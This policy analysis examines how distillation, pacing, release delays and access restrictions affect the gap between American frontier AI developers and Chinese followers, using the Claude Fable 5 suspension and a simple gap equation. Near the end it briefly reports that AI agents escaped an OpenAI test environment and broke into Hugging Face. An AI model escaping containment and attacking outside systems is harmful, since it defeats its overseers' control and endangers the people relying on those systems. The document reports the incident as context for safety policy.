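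But investor enthusiasm can disappear quickly. Zhipu's shares rose more than 1,100% through mid-July, then fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026). By October they were 81% below their June high, and MiniMax was trading below its IPO price, according to Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*. Price cuts and competition from other Chinese developers were among the causes. Restricting American models would not protect Zhipu from DeepSeek.

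A fall in share prices makes it harder for a company to raise more money, though it keeps what it has already raised. Logan Wright of Rhodium expects Chinese developers to depend heavily on a favourable stock market, which he considers a risky bet in China. State funds and related institutions reduce that dependence somewhat, having provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. If Beijing considers these companies important enough, it can support them whether or not foreign customers switch.

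Outside contributors can improve an open-weight model for free, but the developer's next base model usually benefits only if they publish a method or dataset that the developer's staff then use. Fortune says that publishing weights let Chinese developers draw on the global research community and improve their systems more quickly. But when a hospital fine-tunes Kimi K3 on medical questions, it changes only its own copy. Moonshot usually has to train its next base model from the beginning, so the hospital's changes don't carry over.

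Tools carry over more easily from one model to the next. Programmers who adapt a coding application to K3 will probably find it easy to support K4, which helps Moonshot keep customers. They may also write software that runs the model on fewer chips, although that lowers costs for Moonshot's competitors too. Outside contributions probably increase a follower's popularity more than they improve its next model.

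### The Fable 5 suspension as a test

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was a mild restriction, but it shows where some customers went. AI Central's *Grounded* explains that the Commerce Department's order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate them from other users, so it switched the model off for everyone. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* puts the suspension at 19 days.

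Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and requests to Fable 5 returned an error that directed customers to Claude Opus 4.8. Switching to Opus was much easier than switching to a Chinese model.

There seem to be no published usage figures for those 19 days, but figures from before and after show a gradual rise in the use of Chinese models. In April, before the suspension, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. By July, Chinese open-weight models held seven of the top ten places, including the first six. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* attributes this to price.

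Business spending changed less. Ramp, a payments company, tracks what its American customers spend on AI. Among those that spend on it, the share paying for platforms that run open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, Fortune (2026) reports. Executives interviewed for Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also gave price as the reason. Mozilla's technology chief considered frontier models needlessly expensive for everyday work.

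Fable 5's high price is another test of where displaced demand goes, since it discouraged customers without stopping them from using the model. After Fable 5 returned, its share of Anthropic spending by Ramp's 70,000 companies levelled off at 11%. According to 24tv.ua's *Пользователи массово отказываются от лучших продуктов Anthropic в пользу дешевых аналогов*, businesses kept it for their hardest tasks and gave routine work to older Claude models or Chinese open-weight ones. OpenAI also gained from its much cheaper GPT-5.6. The article gives no breakdown of how much spending went to each, but at least some of it stayed with American companies, including Anthropic.

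ChinaTalk likewise expects American companies to lose revenue if the United States slows AI, but says that revenue "wouldn't necessarily flow to the Chinese labs." The Fable 5 episode and the hosting figures support this. Some customers would choose an older American model, and others would run a Chinese one without paying its developer.

The evidence is weaker for customers outside the United States, because Ramp's figures don't cover them, and they were the government's target. A German bank that has seen the US government cut off one model may want a model it can keep, even if the American one is better and comes back within weeks. A long suspension, or several short ones, could drive away customers who stayed through a single 19-day interruption. The effect would also be larger if the restriction covered every American frontier developer, because customers could no longer switch from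 Anthropic to a similarly capable model from OpenAI.

### Blocking distillers without restricting everyone

American companies can try to stop followers from distilling their models without cutting off other customers. When Anthropic bans accounts that Alibaba controls, it loses Alibaba as a customer, but a European company that uses Claude for bookkeeping has no reason to switch. Moonshot might even lose customers if it were cut off from Claude, since people who had unknowingly received Claude's answers through Kimi would get Kimi's own instead.

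Such measures can still affect ordinary users. Fable 5's safeguards against distillation also covered other work on developing frontier models, and at first they weakened its answers without the user's knowledge. Anthropic aimed these limits at Chinese developers, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that the strongest backlash came from Western researchers. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place, but it kept the underlying restriction.

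A researcher who can't use Fable 5 to build models may well turn to an open-weight one. These researchers bring Anthropic little revenue, but they write many of the tools and methods that other developers use, so losing them could matter more than their spending suggests. Still, Anthropic would turn away far more customers by withdrawing the model altogether.

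## What slowing, delaying or closing the frontier would do

A restriction on frontier AI can slow the development of new models, delay their release or limit who may use them. Slowing development shrinks the leading companies' lead but also slows their followers. Delaying releases or limiting access could lengthen the lead, but some customers would switch to the followers.

### Slower development, later release and narrower access

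Slower development, which its advocates call pacing, delays every future teacher model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes it as deliberately running frontier research below its top speed, for example by capping the computing power companies use for it, while they continue to sell their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

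Anthropic has voluntarily taken small steps to slow down. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Followers can still learn from the Claude models already on sale, but they will get the next one later.

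A release delay postpones only outsiders' access to a model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. A developer can train a model's successor while holding the finished model back for testing. The frontier then keeps advancing, while the best model that followers can distill from gets older.

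Narrower access means that a model comes out on time but only approved customers can use it. The US order of June 2026 aimed for this, but Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from everyone to comply. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had never offered Mythos to the public, so followers lost much less from its withdrawal than from Fable's. An access rule deprives followers of a teacher model only if they could reach it before, directly or through a reseller.

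### An illustration with assumed numbers

A short equation helps to compare these policies. Let one point be the progress that the frontier makes in a month at its present pace, and let $G$ be the follower's gap in points. Each month the gap changes by

$$\Delta G = g - a - cG$$

Here $g$ is the leader's speed in points per month (in the earlier formula, it was the growth rate of effective compute). The follower's own speed, $a$, is how fast it would improve with only its own chips, data and researchers. The pull, $c$, is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from released models. The pull matters more when the gap is large, because the follower then has more to learn.

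The gap stops changing when the follower's total speed, $a + cG$, equals the leader's. It settles at

$$G^* = \frac{g-a}{c}$$

Starting from a gap of $G_0$, it approaches that value gradually:

$$G(t) = G^* + (G_0 - G^*)\,e^{-ct}$$

If $g = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 1/14$, the gap settles at 7 points, or seven months, which is the average gap Epoch AI estimates for Chinese models. The follower moves as fast as the leader, but half of its speed comes from the leader's models.

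These numbers are assumptions, though the follower's own speed has some outside support. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That puts the follower's own speed at 0.53. The value of $c$ has no such support and is set to make the gap equal seven.

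If the leader slows to three-quarters speed, the gap settles at 3.5 points. The leader needs 4.7 months to cover that distance at the slower pace, so its lead shrinks less in months than in points. The follower gradually slows to three-quarters speed too. After a year it is 5 points behind and still moving at 0.86 points a month.

If the leader slows to half speed, it improves no faster than the follower would alone. The gap then shrinks towards zero, falling to 3 points after one year and 1.3 after two. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after about 9.7 months and then pulls ahead by half a point a month.

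These results depend heavily on the split between the follower's own speed and the pull. Each row of the table uses a different split, and all four produce the same seven-month gap before any restriction.

| Follower's own speed | Leader at three-quarters speed | Leader at half speed | Leader stops | Followers lose all access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gap settles at 4.7 | Gap settles at 2.3 | Level after 12.9 months | Gap grows by 0.75 a month |
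| 0.5 | Gap settles at 3.5 | Gap shrinks towards 0 | Level after 9.7 months | Gap grows by 0.5 a month |
| 0.8 | Level after 56 months | Level after 18 months | Level after 7.8 months | Gap grows by 0.2 a month |
| 1 (no pull) | Level after 28 months | Level after 14 months | Level after 7 months | Gap stays at 7 |

So a steady seven-month gap is compatible with both the dependence prediction and the displacement prediction. Someone who watches only the gap can't tell whether the follower depends on the leader or happens to move at the same speed. The difference becomes visible only after the leader slows or the follower loses access to its teacher model.

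The choice of row in the table matters little if the leader stops, because the follower catches up in 7 to 13 months in every case. It matters a great deal if the leader slows moderately. At three-quarters speed, the leader loses either half its lead or, in a little over two years, all of it, depending on the row.

### Delaying releases

If the leader keeps developing at full speed but holds back each new model for six months, nothing new comes out during the first six months. The follower keeps learning from the models already on sale and comes within 2.1 points of the best of them. Meanwhile, the leader's unreleased models have advanced by 6 points, so the true gap has grown from 7 points to 8.1.

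Releases then resume, but each model is six months old when it comes out. The follower can learn only from these older models, so it falls further behind until it again trails the best public model by 7 points. Its gap to the true frontier, which includes unreleased models, settles at 13 points. This takes years because the size of the gap has only a weak effect on the follower's progress. A year after releases resume, the follower trails the public frontier by 4.9 points and the true frontier by 10.9.

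Customers, though, compare the models they can buy. Six months into a release delay, when the public gap is smallest, they would see Chinese models only about two months behind American ones and far cheaper. Demand would be most likely to shift to Chinese models then. By the end of the first year, the public gap would widen again to 3.8 points. Politicians would see the same public scores and might conclude that the policy had lost the lead, although the true gap was growing.

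The delay would still leave the leader further ahead unless those customers helped the follower a great deal. The follower's own speed would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.93 for the true gap to return to 7 points.

ChinaTalk reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion by a simpler argument. If distillation and other forms of drafting save Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the true gap between the best models on each side, and perhaps widen it. It doesn't count these delays as pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before.

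### Closing access

If followers lost all contact with the leader's models while the leader continued, $c$ would fall to zero and the gap would grow by half a point a month. It would reach 13 points after a year and keep growing.

No realistic rule would do this, because limiting who may use Claude leaves every other saving from drafting in place. If distillation accounts for half of the pull, ending it would cut $c$ to 1/28, and the gap would rise to 9.4 points after a year and settle at 14. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of where Chinese developers would be without American help, and to Khan's view that the gap would almost double without distillation. The match is not independent evidence, because the one-half comes from the same estimates.

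In the earlier compute formula, the loss was a single setback of about 6.5 months, whereas here it accumulates month by month. The two approaches can give similar results for the first few years but different results for a follower that loses every kind of help. Such a follower would stop losing ground if its chips and methods improved as fast as the leader's, but would fall behind without limit if its own research was slower.

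Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls. The lower half of that range is plausible on the numbers above, but the upper half would require the chip controls to also reduce the follower's own speed. Cutting that speed from 0.5 to 0.3 would widen the settled gap from 14 points to 19.6.

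Restricting access also gives other countries a reason to prepare to switch away from American AI. Hendrix reports that the US government's block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alarmed foreign governments that had been relying on American AI. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* advises other countries to build data centres partly so that they could switch to open-weight models if America cut them off. A European government that follows this advice may keep its American supplier for now, but it can leave much more easily. Slower development gives it less reason to prepare, because the models it already uses stay on sale.

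### What would let a follower overtake

In the equation, displaced demand raises the follower's own speed, because new customers may bring money, data and investment. If that speed rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the follower would settle 5.6 points behind a leader at full speed and 2.1 points behind one at three-quarters speed. The follower would overtake only if its own speed exceeded the leader's, since the pull disappears as the gap closes.

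Parrack's figures suggest how hard this would be. If 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast, speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. A follower that doubled its research computing would go from 0.5 to about 0.71 of the leader's full speed. Any increase would be enough to overtake a leader at half speed, but the follower would need 2.2 times as much computing power to overtake one at three-quarters speed and 3.9 times as much to overtake one at full speed.

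Followers are unlikely to get that much computing from new customers, because little of the revenue reaches an open-weight developer and it can buy few chips. Anthropic's *2028* cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Qian argues that China's abundant, cheap electricity helps it run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. A slowdown in America therefore wouldn't let China use its electricity to take the lead.

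If China pooled its chips, a leader that had slowed down would be in more danger of being overtaken. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts pooling in 2026. The resulting national project has 10% of the world's AI computing power, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. By the square-root rule, that would give the Chinese project an own speed of 0.7 to 0.8, enough to match or pass a leader at three-quarters speed. So far, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers train their own models and compete for chips, but a government that saw a chance to overtake might well force them to cooperate.

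The leader could also speed up again. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its lead in computing power, which lasts for years, and that America could rebuild a research lead it had given up for safety. With the illustrative numbers, a leader that lost its whole lead and then returned to full speed would be 4 points ahead after a year. This assumes that the chip controls hold, the new front-runner doesn't use its position to do serious harm, and the American government notices in time. If models are capable enough, the period without a lead could matter more than how quickly the lead comes back.

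Pacing may also slow a company less than the name suggests. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that planned to work at 90% of its top speed and avoided such accidents might finish no later than one that aimed for full speed.

### Amodei's limit on pacing

ChinaTalk's other scenario restricts the inputs or methods of AI research, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in capability requires multiplying computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. Under the earlier formula, with effective compute growing thirteenfold a year, halving the leader's computing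 power would set it back by about 3.2 months.

That is true of a rule that takes away a fixed share of the leader's computing power. A cap at a fixed amount would be much harsher, because the leader's computing power would stop growing. If better methods alone raised effective compute 3.3 times a year, the leader would advance at about 47% of its former speed, slightly slower than the follower's assumed speed without a teacher. This estimate is optimistic, because finding better methods also takes computing power. A law that takes a fixed share could therefore set the leader back a few months, while a fixed cap could eventually end its lead.

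Amodei is less confident that a leader can slow down alone. "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead," he writes in a passage that Qian quotes. He warns that Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead, which fits the bottom row of the table, where the follower doesn't need the leader. In that case, a leader at three-quarters speed loses a seven-month lead in 28 months. Slowing down has by then delayed the leader's progress by seven months, the same length as the lead it lost.

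If followers depend on the leader's models, a lead allows a longer delay than that. A leader at three-quarters speed takes four years to make three years' progress, a full year of delay, and with the numbers assumed here it is still more than 3.5 points ahead. Amodei's limit is therefore about right for a complete stop but may be much too strict for a moderate slowdown.

The difference matters because Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Freedom Bunker reports that he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. By his own rule, democracies slowing alone could therefore gain a year at best. A lead of 12 to 24 months would cover the full year or two, and Anthropic says tighter policies could secure a lead of that size.

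This explains why Amodei wants to slow AI and block Chinese developers at the same time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, alongside pacing, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. By the equation, if halving the pull would double the gap and slowing the leader to three-quarters speed would halve it, doing both would leave the gap at seven points.

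Amodei seems to have become somewhat more relaxed about the limit. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers worries about China in the November essay by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Donald Trump, by contrast, opposes calls to slow down because the United States can't risk losing that lead.

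Qian doubts any lead would ever feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be before it could slow down, none had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that more was always better. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. This is a fair criticism of a limit that isn't stated as a number. With the equation, people at least have to give a number, because anyone who thinks a slowdown is too dangerous has to say how fast they believe the follower would move alone.

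### Stored answers and the teachers that remain

Followers keep the model outputs they have already collected. A follower with a large store of Claude's final answers may also be able to recreate some of the reasoning that Anthropic now hides. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically.

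The stored answers delay the effect of a cutoff but don't cancel it. If they contain everything a follower could learn from the frontier on the day access ended, the follower would take 9.7 months to reach that level, and by then the leader would be 9.7 points ahead. Without the stored answers, the gap would have grown to 11.8 points in the same time. The answers therefore give the follower a one-time gain of about two months, after which the gap grows by half a point a month with or without them.

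A developer that ignores the restriction is a more serious problem. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was holding its next models back, and says the last of them ranks first on one index of coding agents. Followers need only one good model to distill from, so if Google's public models were two months behind the best model at a more cautious company, that company's restriction would work like a two-month release delay. The gap between followers and that company's best model would settle at 9 points instead of 7. If Google were ahead, the restriction would have no effect on followers.

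Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company acting alone can do little to slow followers and mainly falls behind its American rivals. This objection is much weaker against a law that covers every American frontier developer, because the open-weight models that followers could still distill from trail the frontier. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, though some of that coordination would need government support to be legal.

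### Whether a cutoff would make followers more original

The newsletter AI Under Heaven argues that copying keeps Chinese developers in second place. It cites Chris Miller's *Chip War*, which describes a Soviet official giving engineers a smuggled Texan microchip and ordering them to copy it exactly. Miller believes this policy doomed the Soviet chip industry to stay behind. The newsletter describes a similar pattern in Chinese AI, where equivalents of new American models tend to appear four to six months later. A source told the newsletter's author that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

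If this is right, cutting followers off could help them. The Economist article in Hindustan Times warns that American companies may regret a cutoff, since a China that learns from American models may be preferable to one that finds its own way to the frontier. China's government may also push for this independence. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to any deal on pacing that leaves it permanently second, and a cutoff that worked would leave it permanently second without a deal.

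But with the numbers used here, a follower that lost all outside help would need to double its own speed through original work just to stop falling further behind, and more than double it to catch up. ByteDance has far more income than Moonshot or Zhipu, yet its founder acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing the company to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times.

The argument is stronger over ten years. If Soviet engineers had designed their own chips in the 1960s, they would probably have built worse ones at first, and no one can say when, or whether, they would have caught up. A follower with plenty of talent and a growing domestic chip industry might eventually gain from being forced to work alone. Accepting that risk is worth considering if a restriction is meant to get through the next two or three years safely, but it is a poor basis for a permanent policy.

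The objection also applies mainly to closing access. If American companies slow down but keep selling their models, copying remains the cheapest way for followers to improve, so they have no new reason to stop. AI Under Heaven concludes that a slowdown "may be no bad thing" for this reason. It predicts that the United States will stay ahead as long as Chinese developers feel pressure to imitate American ones.

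### When AI does the research

The illustration assumes constant speeds, which may soon be unrealistic. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. Suppose that such help doubles a developer's own speed once its models are good enough, and that the leader reaches this point some months before the follower. Once both have reached it, their own speeds are 2 and 1 points a month, and the gap settles at 14 points, twice what it was before. The follower is still seven months behind, because the leader now covers two points a month.

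Automated research would favour the side with more chips if experiments still needed computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers would speed up progress only about 25-fold, because they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Anthropic likewise expects an advantage in computing power to produce better methods, which would then produce a more durable lead. Some Chinese researchers told The Economist they fear missing out because AI that builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

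But AI Under Heaven points out that if a Chinese developer distilled a system able to improve itself, China would never need to copy an American model again. This is a reason to protect such models more strictly than others, even if that also restricts customers who would never misuse them.

A speed limit on automated research could be risky if it applied only to the leader. Suppose the law held the leader at its old speed of 1, while the follower used its own models to double its speed from 0.5 to 1. The gap would shrink towards zero, and any further improvement would put the follower ahead. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model is much milder, and the follower would still reach the necessary level later and with fewer chips. However, Amodei's limit is most likely to be right in this case, because the follower would no longer need a teacher.

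### Models that stay inside the company

A release delay keeps new models from followers, but the leader can still use them. *America First* presents this as an advantage and describes a scenario in which American companies would preserve their lead by coordinating to slow the release of new capabilities to the public while continuing to make progress internally. If the withheld models made the leader's own research 10% faster, a six-month delay would eventually produce a gap of 15 points instead of 13.

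Delaying releases is much less attractive as a safety measure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments, so holding back a release would not have prevented the attack. Outsiders would also know less about what the most capable models could do. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses part of the problem because it applies to a new model's use inside the company, except for safety research. If a law required release delays, a longer internal wait could keep companies from spending the entire delay building an even more powerful model.

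A lead made of unreleased models also depends on keeping them secure. Parrack warns that a rival who stole the weights could erase most or all of the lead overnight, and says frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. After a six-month delay took full effect, a successful theft would give the follower 13 points at once, almost twice as many as before the delay. Parrack therefore wants companies to spend some of the time gained by pacing on securing their models.
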